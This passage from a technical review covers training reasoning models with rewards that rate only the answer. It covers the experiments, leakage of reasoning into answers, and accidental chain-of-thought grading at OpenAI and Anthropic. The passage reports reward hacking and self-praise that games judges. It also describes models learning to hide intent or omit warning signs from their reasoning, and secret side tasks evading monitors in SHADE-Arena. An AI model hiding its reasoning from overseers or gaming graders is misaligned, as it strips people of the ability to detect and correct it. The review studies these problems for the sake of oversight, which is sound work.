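To see which requests benefit from thinking, the researchers sorted unused instructions into 20 categories, with 200 in each, and had GPT-4 compare the two trained models' responses. Thinking helped with research and calculation and, less predictably, with marketing, health, and language and translation. The ranking of the categories changed a lot depending on the judge and the thought prompt. Only a few categories, including mathematics, reasoning, and language and translation, improved consistently, so the result for marketing may not be reliable.

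Thinking brought no gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose known answers make a judge unnecessary. The starting model scored 79.2% without a thought prompt, because it already wrote out its calculations in the response. After training, the direct baseline scored 77.6%, models with generic thoughts about 78%, and the model with specific thoughts 70.6%. When the researchers told the models to output only the number, the direct baseline fell to 51.3%. The thinking models fell to between 10.2% and 43.4%, although they could still calculate in their thoughts. The thinking models had probably been doing most of their calculations in the response.

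The researchers blame a set-up that wasn't designed for mathematics. Only 2.2% of the human-written training instructions were mathematical, and they suggest adding more, along with a judge that can check the answers. Training also shortened the thoughts, although nobody rated their length. Generic thoughts shrank from 815 characters to 314 over four rounds, which leaves little room for a long calculation. In other cases the model thought too much, drafting and evaluating repeatedly until it gave a wrong answer or none.

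### What the comparison isolates

Because the two models had the same judge, instructions and loss, the difference between them comes from the thoughts. Thinking gives a model both a chance to plan and extra computation. After four rounds, the model with the specific prompt was still writing about 1,500 characters of thought per request. No baseline used as many tokens in another way, such as by writing several answers and having a judge choose among them. The experiment shows that thinking beat answering once, but not that it was the best use of the extra tokens.

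It also doesn't show that hiding the thoughts from the judge helped, because every run hid them.

A preference for longer answers probably doesn't explain the gain. After the first round, the baseline's responses averaged 2,787 characters and those of the two thinking models averaged 1,638 and 1,431, so a preference for length would have favoured the baseline. It is harder to rule out that the training judge and the GPT-4 judge that graded the benchmarks share some other preference, such as one for confident or neatly organised text. A model could use its thoughts to plan answers that fit that preference.

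### Longer reasoning and a stronger reward model

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 7,500 real user requests, mainly with GRPO. Their reward model, Skywork, was trained on human preferences and scored only the response, not the reasoning. For each model that reasoned before answering, they trained a matching one that answered directly.

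Most of the models first learned to reason from about 6,000 demonstrations written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since Google doesn't reveal Gemini's actual reasoning, the researchers asked it to write a plan before each response. The direct twins learned from the same responses with the plans removed. In separate runs, called "zero" training, the researchers skipped the demonstrations and used a prompt instead.

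The table shows the average score on three chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v2 and WildBench. The average can be negative because WildBench scores run from −100 to 100.

| Starting model | Direct, before RLHF | Reasoning, before RLHF | Direct, after | Reasoning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, with demonstrations | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen base, with demonstrations | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
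| Llama Instruct, with demonstrations | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen Instruct, with demonstrations | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama base, zero | −28.4 | −28.7 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen base, zero | −19.8 | −20.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

The reasoning model finished ahead in every row, by 3.3 to 8.2 points. But in the first four rows it was already ahead after the demonstrations, and for the two base models its lead shrank during RLHF. The zero runs are better evidence because their reasoning models learned only from ratings of their answers. These models started slightly behind and finished 5.8 and 5.5 points ahead. Reasoning also helped in most runs with two other training algorithms, DPO and PPO, though with PPO the Llama base model scored 25.2 with or without reasoning.

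Outside chat the results were mixed. Reasoning lowered the Qwen base model's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, from 72.8% to 67.3%, and the Llama base model's creative writing score from 84.2 to 80.9. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the reasoning versions of the four models that had seen demonstrations scored between 5.4 points lower and 0.6 points higher than their counterparts that answered directly. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that the reward model was trained mostly on general chat. When they mixed chat requests with mathematics problems that a program could check, the reasoning model scored higher than the direct model on both chat and mathematics, reaching 24.0% on MATH-500 compared with 21.4%.

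The choice of reward model mattered more than the reasoning did. With ArmoRM as the reward model, the Llama base model's chat average was 8.8 when it answered directly and 14.8 when it reasoned. With a newer version of Skywork, the two figures were 33.1 and 39.0. The way a judge's opinion is converted into a reward matters too. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that compare two answers in words. The reward is usually the probability the judge gives to one answer being better. Rewarding answers for their rank among other answers instead raised the trained model's AlpacaEval 2 result from 35.8% to 41.3%, about as large a gain as reasoning brings.

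Bhaskar and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning in the Llama base model that had learned from demonstrations. It normally wrote about 260 tokens of reasoning. When they cut it off before 128, its chat average fell from 35.4 to 27.2, below the direct model's 32.1. Part of that drop may come from interrupting a plan halfway, which didn't happen in training. When they prompted the model to continue past 512 tokens, the average rose to 37.5. But extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model without this training, to plan before responding, its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 42.0% to 21.8%.

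### Better answers or better-liked answers

Language models graded all these chat benchmarks, so Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether reasoning made their models better at exploiting what graders reward. They added a bonus to the reward for any response containing the word "absolutely". Reasoning helped the model learn to exploit the bonus sooner. After 70 training steps, 96% of the reasoning model's responses contained the word, compared with 19% of the direct model's. By step 100, both were at about 95%.

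With the normal reward, both models' answers grew by about the same amount, 170 words with reasoning and 166 without, so length again doesn't explain the gap. The direct model added more bullet points. The reasoning model more often ended by offering further help and more often praised its own response as comprehensive or thorough. The share of responses with such self-praise rose by 22 percentage points with reasoning and 11 without. If the graders favor self-praise, it inflates the measured benefit of reasoning.

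In a blind comparison, human readers also preferred the reasoning model's answers on 31 of 50 WildBench requests (62%). If both models were equally likely to win, a result at least this favourable would occur about 6% of the time. This is consistent with a real improvement, but the sample is too small to establish one.

The best model in the study, with 8 billion parameters, scored 58.7% on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of GPT-4o's 56.5%. On Arena-Hard v2, where many requests involve mathematics or programming, it scored 22.9%, behind GPT-4o's 32.1%. A small model can probably catch up with a larger one more easily in presentation than in knowledge.

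### Letting the reward model read the reasoning

Bhaskar and colleagues ran the comparison that the TPO experiment lacked. They trained the Llama base model again with a reward model that scored the reasoning and the response together. Its average over their seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4, and its Arena-Hard v2 score fell from 15.9 to 9.2. Scores on instruction following and general knowledge rose slightly. The researchers conclude that the reward model wasn't calibrated to judge reasoning. The result supports answer-only rating when the reward model was trained only on responses, but one designed to judge reasoning might do better.

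*Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for the reasoning. For each training request, GPT-4o used a preferred and a rejected response to write a checklist of what a good answer should take into account. During training, a second model scored the reasoning on each checklist item. The average score s, between 2 and 10, became a reward of (s − 6)/4, or zero if s was below 6.

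In the researchers' tests, the quality of the reasoning and the quality of the answer had a correlation of about 0.5, so adding the reasoning's checklist reward directly would partly count the answer twice. The researchers therefore subtracted the part of that reward that the answer's own rating predicted. Suppose the reasoning scores 8, which gives a checklist reward of 0.5. If the answer's rating is 0.6 and checklist rewards have recently been half the answer ratings, the predicted reward is 0.3 and the model gets a bonus of 0.2. A negative result counts as zero, so poor reasoning never directly lowers the model's reward.

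Training this way beat training on the answer's rating alone on five small models. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the new models' win rate exceeded their loss rate by 7.7 to 10.9 percentage points, averaged over three test sets. But the new models also had more information to learn from, because the checklists brought GPT-4o's view of each request into training. A fairer comparison would give the same checklists to a judge that reads only the answer.

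*R2-Write* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to open-ended writing. Its reward counts how the model reflects on and revises its text while thinking, but only when the answer itself gets a positive rating, so that the model isn't rewarded for well-structured reasoning that ends in a bad answer.

### When the reasoning moves into the answer

All these comparisons assume that the model keeps its reasoning separate from the answer being rated. Training can undermine this separation, because ratings that depend on correctness reinforce reasoning wherever the model puts it, including in the answer.

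The problem is easiest to see in hybrid models, which can think first or answer directly. To save computation, some developers reward a correct answer more if the model gives it without thinking first. The software usually counts an output as non-thinking if its first token closes the thinking block. In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined AutoThink, a model trained this way, after its first stage of training. It would close the block and then reason at length in the answer, with words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", while still qualifying for the higher reward. On 2024 AIME problems, its "non-thinking" outputs averaged 10,845 tokens and its thinking outputs 11,976.

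Gan and colleagues address this by setting a separate length limit on non-thinking answers for each question. A single fixed limit works poorly because a direct answer to a hard question can be longer than the reasoning for an easy one. For each question, the limit is twice the average length of what the model writes after its thinking, in the outputs where it does think. If that average is 400 tokens, the limit is 800. A non-thinking answer over the limit scores −2, which is lower than the score for a wrong answer within it. After training, fewer than 10% of non-thinking outputs on each of five mathematics benchmarks contained reasoning like that in the hidden thinking. Overall token use fell by about half, and accuracy rose.

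Reasoning can also leak into the answer without a bonus for skipping the thinking. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with thinking switched off. In these models, the software does this by inserting an empty thinking block before the answer. A program rewarded only correct final answers. On 90 AIME problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the number of words like "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer. The original model scored 74% with thinking switched on, so the training had recovered part of an ability the model already had.

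To test whether this explained the gain, Zhu and colleagues identified eight directions in the model's internal activations that capture the difference between its two modes. While the trained model wrote its answers, they reset only those directions to the original model's values. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model scored 18.9%, so the reset removed 75% of the gain. Resetting eight directions along which the activations generally vary a lot removed 22%. Each figure is based on 180 answers, so the shares are approximate, but the difference between them is large.

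The cause appears to be the ordinary policy gradient. Among answers to the same question, correct ones resembled the model's own thinking slightly more than wrong ones did. A single update based on these ratings moved the activations towards the thinking mode. When the researchers shuffled the ratings among the answers to each question, the activations moved slightly the other way instead.

When reasoning leaks into the answer, an answer-only rater reads it. A program that checks only the final number ignores the reasoning, but a person or a reward model would judge it as part of the answer. Leakage also complicates the comparisons above. A direct baseline may reason in its answers too, as Llama did on GSM8K before any of the TPO training, so the gap between a thinking model and its direct baseline can understate how much reasoning helps.

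Forbidding visible reasoning can make answers less accurate. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested models that continued to reason in their answers with thinking switched off. On open-ended questions, strict instructions to give only the answer lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average, and much visible reasoning remained. Accuracy also fell when the researchers began the answer for the model, least on yes-or-no questions and most on open-ended ones.

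Developers may still want short answers from a model they sell as answering directly. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the direct version of JetBrains' coding model began to reason in its answers during reinforcement learning. One answer about a number with 15 divisors expressed doubt with "Wait" five times in a few lines. In response, the developers reduced the reward for correct answers that contained words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", in three steps depending on how many there were. They did not apply the penalty where such words belonged in the output.

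Near the end of training, the average mathematics answer contained 7.3 of these words without the penalty and 0.6 with it. The drop per 1,000 characters was smaller, from 0.75 to 0.21. Dividing the first measure by the second suggests that answers shrank from roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900, and therefore lost much of their reasoning along with the words. But the penalty counts only words on a list, so a model could also learn to reason in its answer without using them.

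## What do developers rate in practice, and what happened when reasoning was exposed?

DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic have described which parts of an output their raters read. Each company keeps the reasoning from at least some of its raters, but other raters at each company have read it. DeepSeek deliberately included the reasoning in its safety rating. OpenAI and Anthropic exposed it mostly by mistake, and the mistakes went unnoticed while the companies trained several models.

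### DeepSeek's split ratings

DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning in two stages. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward in the second stage as a sum of three parts:

**reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward**

The reasoning reward applies to problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and the general reward applies to other requests. The parts have these formulas:

**reasoning reward = accuracy + format**

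**general reward = reward model's score + format**

**language reward = words of the reasoning in the target language / all words of the reasoning**

The accuracy score comes from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. DeepSeek did not use reward models for problems scored this way because it had seen models learn to exploit reward models in large training runs. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computation.

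General requests need a reward model, and DeepSeek built two, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each request belongs to one of these categories, and only the reward model for that category scores the output. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted the rating to measure how useful the response is to the user and to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning behind it. To get training data, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of responses to the same request. V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs whose average scores clearly differed. Preferred and rejected responses were similar in length across the whole set, so the data gave the reward model little basis for favouring long answers.

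DeepSeek trained its safety model on 106,000 requests, each with a response and a label of "safe" or "unsafe". The safety model scores the reasoning and the summary together, because DeepSeek wanted to catch harmful content wherever the language model writes it. Suppose a user asks how to make a poison, and the language model works out a recipe in its reasoning but declines in its summary. A rater who saw only the summary would approve. The safety model can give the output a low score, and the update then makes such reasoning rarer. The drawback is that the language model may learn to omit revealing material from its reasoning.

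DeepSeek added the language reward because R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. The reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can read. It applies to both reasoning problems and general requests, so the total reward depends on the reasoning even for a helpfulness request, where the reward model never receives the reasoning as input.

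The language reward is usually too small to make a wrong answer outscore a right one. A right answer in the proper format, with a fifth of its reasoning in the wrong language, scores 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8. A wrong answer in the proper format, with all its reasoning in the right language, scores 2. But GRPO, DeepSeek's training rule, adjusts each rating by the mean and standard deviation of the ratings of all outputs for the same request, so only differences between those outputs affect training.

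Suppose all 16 outputs for a question are right, but fifteen reason entirely in English and one uses 10% Chinese words. The fifteen each total 3, and the mixed one totals 2.9. After the adjustment, the fifteen get about +0.26 each and the mixed one gets −3.87. If the mixed output had only 1% Chinese words, the adjusted ratings would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. So on questions the model always gets right, a small reward on the reasoning can determine the whole rating.

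DeepSeek also used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

### Deliberative alignment

In December 2024, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, its method for teaching safety rules to reasoning models. The first stage trains the model's reasoning directly, and the second stage does not rate it.

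In the first stage, a model gets a request and OpenAI's written safety rules. It reasons about which rules apply and then answers. The developers then remove the rules from the prompt and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer. This is a form of the context distillation described earlier, except that the examples include the reasoning.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. A judge model that is given the rules scores the answers, but the developers hide the reasoning from it. They wanted to avoid putting direct pressure on the reasoning because that could encourage the model being trained to reason deceptively. OpenAI's later *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) supports this concern, since models penalised for their reasoning learned to hide their intent.

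The first stage has a loss on z\*, and the second has a rating R(x, y). Suppose two outputs contain the same refusal, but one cites the right rule in its reasoning and the other cites an irrelevant one. The second-stage judge gives them the same score. First-stage training treats them differently because its examples demonstrate which rule to cite. Reasoning can therefore follow a pattern that developers chose even if no rater scores it, and a model that cites a rule may partly be imitating its training examples.

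### Anthropic's policy

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that describes the model's abilities and safety tests. The paragraph clarified that the company still did not train on the model's chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave a more detailed account for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model available only to selected customers. Anthropic stated that, with two exceptions, it does not train against any monitoring of a model's chain of thought or internal activations.

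Supervised training is one exception. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, and filters that could read the reasoning removed some of these transcripts. A filter doesn't rate the new model's outputs, but it selects what the model imitates. Suppose 5% of the old transcripts contain reasoning that plans to cheat on a test, and the filter removes four fifths of them. About 1% of the remaining transcripts then contain such reasoning. If the filter misses transcripts in which an earlier model cheats without mentioning it, these make up a larger share of the transcripts used to train the new model.

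The other exception is a technical error that let reward code see the reasoning in some reinforcement learning. 

Anthropic also says that each generation of Claude learns early in its training from transcripts of the previous generation, and that some of the earliest models in this chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A reward the company no longer gives can therefore still affect how its current models reason.

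The policy protects Anthropic's safety tests. The company uses evaluations and monitors to look for misaligned behaviour. If it trained a model against these, the model could learn to pass them without behaving better elsewhere. Anthropic warns that supervising the reasoning could also teach a model to pass evaluations this way, even ones that look quite different from the training tasks. It therefore keeps its training monitors as a held-out test. When a monitor finds a problem, the developers may fix a faulty reward or write new training data, but they don't use the monitor's output as a reward.

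### How Claude's reasoning reached the reward code

The error affected about 8% of the episodes (attempts at a task) in Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. Anthropic traced it to three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In some cases, the raters that received the reasoning were preference models, also called reward models. A program that extracts a number from the end of an output may receive the reasoning and ignore it, but a preference model processes all the text it gets, so the wording of the reasoning can change its score. The 8% counts every episode in which the reward code had access to the reasoning, so the reasoning probably changed the score in fewer. But the error was concentrated in three domains, where it could have affected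 the model's behavior much more than an average over all episodes suggests.

Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long reasoning, earlier models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's control over its chain of thought. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so the error may not have caused the improvement.

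*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI risk research group Redwood Research, lists two earlier cases in which raters saw Claude's reasoning. Redwood attributes the Claude Opus 4 case to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid training against the reasoning. In Opus 4.6, a separate technical error affected less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing that error, which might have prevented the larger one in Mythos Preview.

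In August, Anthropic published new estimates of the share of training episodes with leaked reasoning. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026) quotes them in a review also titled *Anthropic Risk Report*: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, and the quoted passage includes no reason for the difference. The new figures count episodes that Anthropic trained on, so part of the difference may come from episodes that it discarded. The low figure for Opus 4.6 shows that the 8% does not apply to the other models with the same error.

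Anthropic also admitted that it had believed almost all the leaks were fixed, then found more. The review therefore treats the new estimates as lower bounds. According to the review, Anthropic now believes the leaks substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning (how well a reader can predict the model's behaviour from it), as the SHADE-Arena result suggested. But the company saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

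Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that the errors are not the main reason. Greenblatt thinks Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its thinking and its answer, and sometimes thinks in the answer. A rater who sees only the answer then reads that thinking. These ratings could teach the model a style of reasoning that carries over to its hidden reasoning, even if the software separates the hidden reasoning from the answer perfectly.

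The errors had limited consequences for Anthropic's safety case, because the company relied little on reading its models' reasoning. It had already warned that doing so is not a reliable way to detect when a model is attempting something harmful. Redwood worried more about what the errors implied for future models. A company that can't reliably keep one kind of information out of its rewards may make similar mistakes in safety tests it does depend on.

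### OpenAI's accidental grading

While criticising Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then disclosed a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect training on reasoning, used it to scan past runs, and found that some graders (judge models whose scores fed into the reward) had received the reasoning of recent models.

OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the reasoning, any actions and the answer. OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done substantial damage, and the reviewer mostly agreed.

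OpenAI's main evidence was that giving the grader access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on its scores, and that the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found that the monitorability score was unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

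The reviewer took this as moderately strong evidence against serious damage, because a large effect would probably have shown up in one of the two measurements. The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had raised. The rest was about effects too small or too narrow for these measurements to detect.

To measure the effect on scores, OpenAI compared a grader that saw the reasoning with one that didn't. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. The reviewer points out that such a pair might disagree 3% of the time. The comparison could miss a 1% change in scores caused by access to the reasoning. Even if chance, rather than the instructions, were the only source of variation, distinguishing a 3% disagreement rate from 4% would take about 2,700 comparisons of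 each kind, and distinguishing 3% from 3.1% would take more than 200,000.

The monitorability score has a different limitation. It averages over many tests, so a model could learn to leave one rare kind of statement out of its reasoning and still get the same score. The reviewer imagines that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and that the grader lowered the reward only in those cases. The model might then stop mentioning such goals during training, while its reasoning otherwise looked the same.

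The review contains an arithmetic error in the power-seeking case. It gives the share of all trajectories in which the reasoning would change the reward as 1.5% × 0.1% = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but the correct product is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 15 trajectories in a million. The printed number fits another case in the review, in which access to the reasoning changes 1% of the grader's scores. For that case, the reviewer supposes that the whole training run might have covered ten trillion tokens, so up to 1.5 billion tokens would be affected. The same calculation gives up to 150 million for the power-seeking case.

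### How much damage a weak signal can do

Whether 150 million tokens would be enough depends on how training responds to a weak signal. Suppose the grader's score has a large part that depends on the answer and a small part, of size ε, that depends on the reasoning:

**R(x, z, y) = A(x, y) + ε · C(x, z)**

The policy gradient is proportional to the rating, so the two parts contribute separately. The second part adds

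**ε · E[C(x, z) · ∇log π(z, y|x)]**

to the average update. This contribution is small, but it pushes in a consistent direction at every step, while the random variation in the answer's score tends to cancel out. The reviewer therefore estimates that training on N trajectories with ε = 10⁻⁴ changes the reasoning about as much as training on 10⁻⁴ · N trajectories in which the reasoning alone determines the reward. A billion trajectories with the weak signal would be equivalent to 100,000 with the full one.

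The reviewer suspects that even 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of OpenAI's training would exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. The corrected product gives a tenth as much training for the power-seeking case, so this comparison is weaker than the review suggests. Outsiders can't settle the question because the amount of training is a trade secret.

The estimate assumes a plain policy gradient with small steps. A rule like GRPO can make a weak signal much stronger. As in the example with Chinese words, if all the answers to a request would otherwise get the same rating, a tiny deduction for one output's reasoning becomes an adjusted rating of −3.87, whatever the size of the deduction. The effect would be smaller when the answers' ratings differ, since the standard deviation is then much larger than the deduction. A bound on the average influence of the reasoning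 could therefore underestimate its effect on training, depending on the rule and on how often answers tie.

OpenAI tested how models respond to pressure on their reasoning. In all but one of its experiments, the pressure affected more samples than it had in any released model, but it did not change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The reviewer found this evidence compelling for those properties. But a model may learn to omit a rare admission faster than it learns to sound more confident, and the reviewer would like to see experiments on admissions of misaligned behaviour.

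The reviewer estimates a chance of about 3% that the grading taught these models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or similar warning signs. Even then, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to cause damage, because the model would have to plan it. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals. Later models could inherit the habit, since OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones.

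How convincing this is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The company added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication, but some of its claims still rest on evidence it did not share. The reviewer finds the conclusion very reasonable if that evidence supports the claims. A reader who suspects OpenAI of reporting only favourable results would have little reason to accept the conclusion.

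OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking had a lower overall monitorability score than the older GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI attributes part of the decline to its tests. In two of them, the monitor correctly detected that the model had used a planted hint in its reasoning, but the scoring counted this as a false alarm because the hint had not changed the final answer in the expected way. The monitor did miss more cases than with GPT-5 Thinking on tests with impossible tasks, but it did better on tests of misaligned behaviour by agents, scoring near 100%. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the accidental grading. The score stayed steady during the affected training, which suggests that most of the decline has another cause.

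### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood Research proposes a more direct test for exposure. A developer samples finished transcripts from training, edits only the reasoning, and reruns the reward function. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the reasoning is influencing it. This tests whether the actual training software satisfies the defining property of answer-only rating, R(x, z, y) = R(x, z′, y).

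Suppose the request is 17 × 24, and the model adds 340 and 68 in its reasoning and answers 408. The developer replaces the reasoning with "I can't work this out, so I'll guess" and resubmits the transcript. A program that compares only the final answer with the known solution returns 1 both times. A judge model that should see only the answer might give 9 out of 10 the first time and 5 the second, which would suggest that its input includes the reasoning.

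A single pair isn't enough for a judge whose scores vary by chance. If repeated scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The average difference over 400 transcripts then has a standard error of about 0.07. An average drop of 0.3 points would be clear evidence of exposure, but a drop of 0.03 would not, and the developer would need about 8,900 transcripts for that drop to be twice its standard error.

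The choice of replacement reasoning affects what the test can detect. If the developer swaps in reasoning from another output for the same request, a judge that reads it will raise some scores and lower others, and the average change may be close to zero. In that case, the developer should compare the spread of the changes with the spread from scoring unchanged transcripts twice. Planting the same flaw in every transcript shifts scores consistently, but only if the judge reacts to that flaw. In the reviewer's power-seeking case, a judge might ignore doubts about arithmetic and penalize only statements about power.

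For such rare content, planting statements in transcripts has a large advantage over comparing graders on ordinary transcripts. If 0.1% of trajectories mention power-seeking goals, a random sample of 1,000 contains about one. A developer who inserts such a statement into 1,000 transcripts can test the grader's response 1,000 times.

The test can also miss faulty code that uses the reasoning only in unusual cases. For example, a checker might take the last number anywhere in the output. As long as the answer contains a number, changing the reasoning has no effect. But if the model reaches its token limit before it answers, the checker takes a number from the reasoning, and the model can earn a reward without giving an answer. The developer would find this bug only by including unfinished outputs in the test.

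A simpler way for the developer to check for access is to put a random string into the reasoning and search for it in the text the rater receives. Finding the string proves that the rater can see the reasoning, even if the reasoning has not yet affected a score.

### What a random audit would catch

People can also look for exposed reasoning themselves. Redwood estimates that someone who read 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the 8% error, provided that this person knew to look for reasoning. If a share p of the inputs contains reasoning, the chance that at least one of 100 does is

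**1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰**

The table applies this formula to the reported exposures, assuming the auditor recognises reasoning whenever it appears. The last column shows how many inputs the auditor would have to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one that contains reasoning.

| Exposure | Share of episodes | Chance of a find in 100 inputs | Inputs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April estimate | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
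| Mythos Preview, August estimate | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | about 1,100 |
| Opus 4.6, August estimate | 0.2% | 18% | about 1,500 |
| Opus 4.6, earlier error | under 0.01% | under 1% | at least 30,000 |

An audit of 100 inputs would almost certainly have found the largest exposure but very likely have missed the smallest. Redwood notes that even the smallest could have influenced the model, because it came near the end of training. It suggests directing some audits at especially influential parts of training like this one.

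Auditors can do better than random sampling if they know how errors arise. Redwood speculates that many teams at Anthropic were building training environments, the software that sets tasks and scores attempts, and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. A bug in one environment would then expose the reasoning in most or all of its episodes. Reading a few inputs from every environment would catch the bug, while a random sample of the whole run may include nothing from a small environment.

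Developers have to run such checks before they train a model for release, when they may not have a representative sample of the environments to audit. Redwood thinks noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken someone a few hours. It estimates that in a couple of weeks, one person could have built a process that would catch most faulty environments before training.

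## Does unrated reasoning stay an honest record?

Developers go to this trouble because they want to use the reasoning for oversight. A monitor, which can be a person or another model, reads it for signs of cheating or deception that the answer doesn't show. The argument for trusting unrated reasoning has three steps:

1. A rater who never sees the reasoning can't reward it for looking good.
2. Training therefore gives the model no direct incentive to disguise its reasoning.
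3. Overseers can therefore learn from the reasoning what the model is doing and why.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares hidden reasoning to private thought in people, who aren't punished for what they think. When a user asks a chat model to think step by step, the steps are part of the answer, so they have to be helpful and harmless. A reasoning model learns in training that its hidden reasoning doesn't have to be either. OpenAI adds that reinforcement learning in effect searches for the reasoning that best helps the model reach a well-rated answer, so the hidden reasoning should contain thinking that the answer depends on.

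### What answer-only rating does to candour

In answer-only rating, the rater doesn't see the reasoning and so can't reward it for looking good. This requires software that hides the reasoning from every rater, and the software at OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes failed to do so.

Suppose a model sometimes passes a programming test by a shortcut. Its reasoning mentions the shortcut in 80% of these outputs and describes an honest solution instead in the other 20%. If the resulting programs get the same ratings, both kinds of reasoning have the same average rating V(z), so on average the update favours neither and the split stays at 80 to 20. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's page, Guan, Wang and colleagues likewise argue that a model has no incentive to leave relevant information out of its reasoning or to encode it without direct pressure on the reasoning's style or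 content. Training may even make the model mention something more often if doing so helps it get a good rating.

By the same calculation, a model that mentioned the shortcut only 20% of the time before training would still mention it only 20% of the time afterwards. This is a weakness in the argument, because answer-only rating preserves existing candour without creating any. How honest the reasoning is therefore depends heavily on the model's habits before reinforcement learning starts.

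A length limit can also discourage candour, even if no rater reads the reasoning. Suppose candid remarks make the reasoning slightly longer, so that 2% of outputs reach the token limit before the answer instead of 1%. If finished answers score 1 and unfinished ones 0, candid reasoning averages 0.98 and terse reasoning 0.99, so training slightly favours leaving the remarks out. Guan and colleagues note that ordinary language isn't the most compact way to store information, so length limits could push reasoning towards a more efficient language that people can't follow. Random noise in the updates could also make the language drift.

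### Indirect pressures

The reasoning and the answer share the model's weights, so an update meant for one can change the other. Guan and colleagues call the boundary between them "porous". According to Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's accidental grading, researchers have observed that rating only the answers can affect the reasoning. Rating the reasoning directly can also make it less informative, as Guan and colleagues confirmed in a deliberate test.

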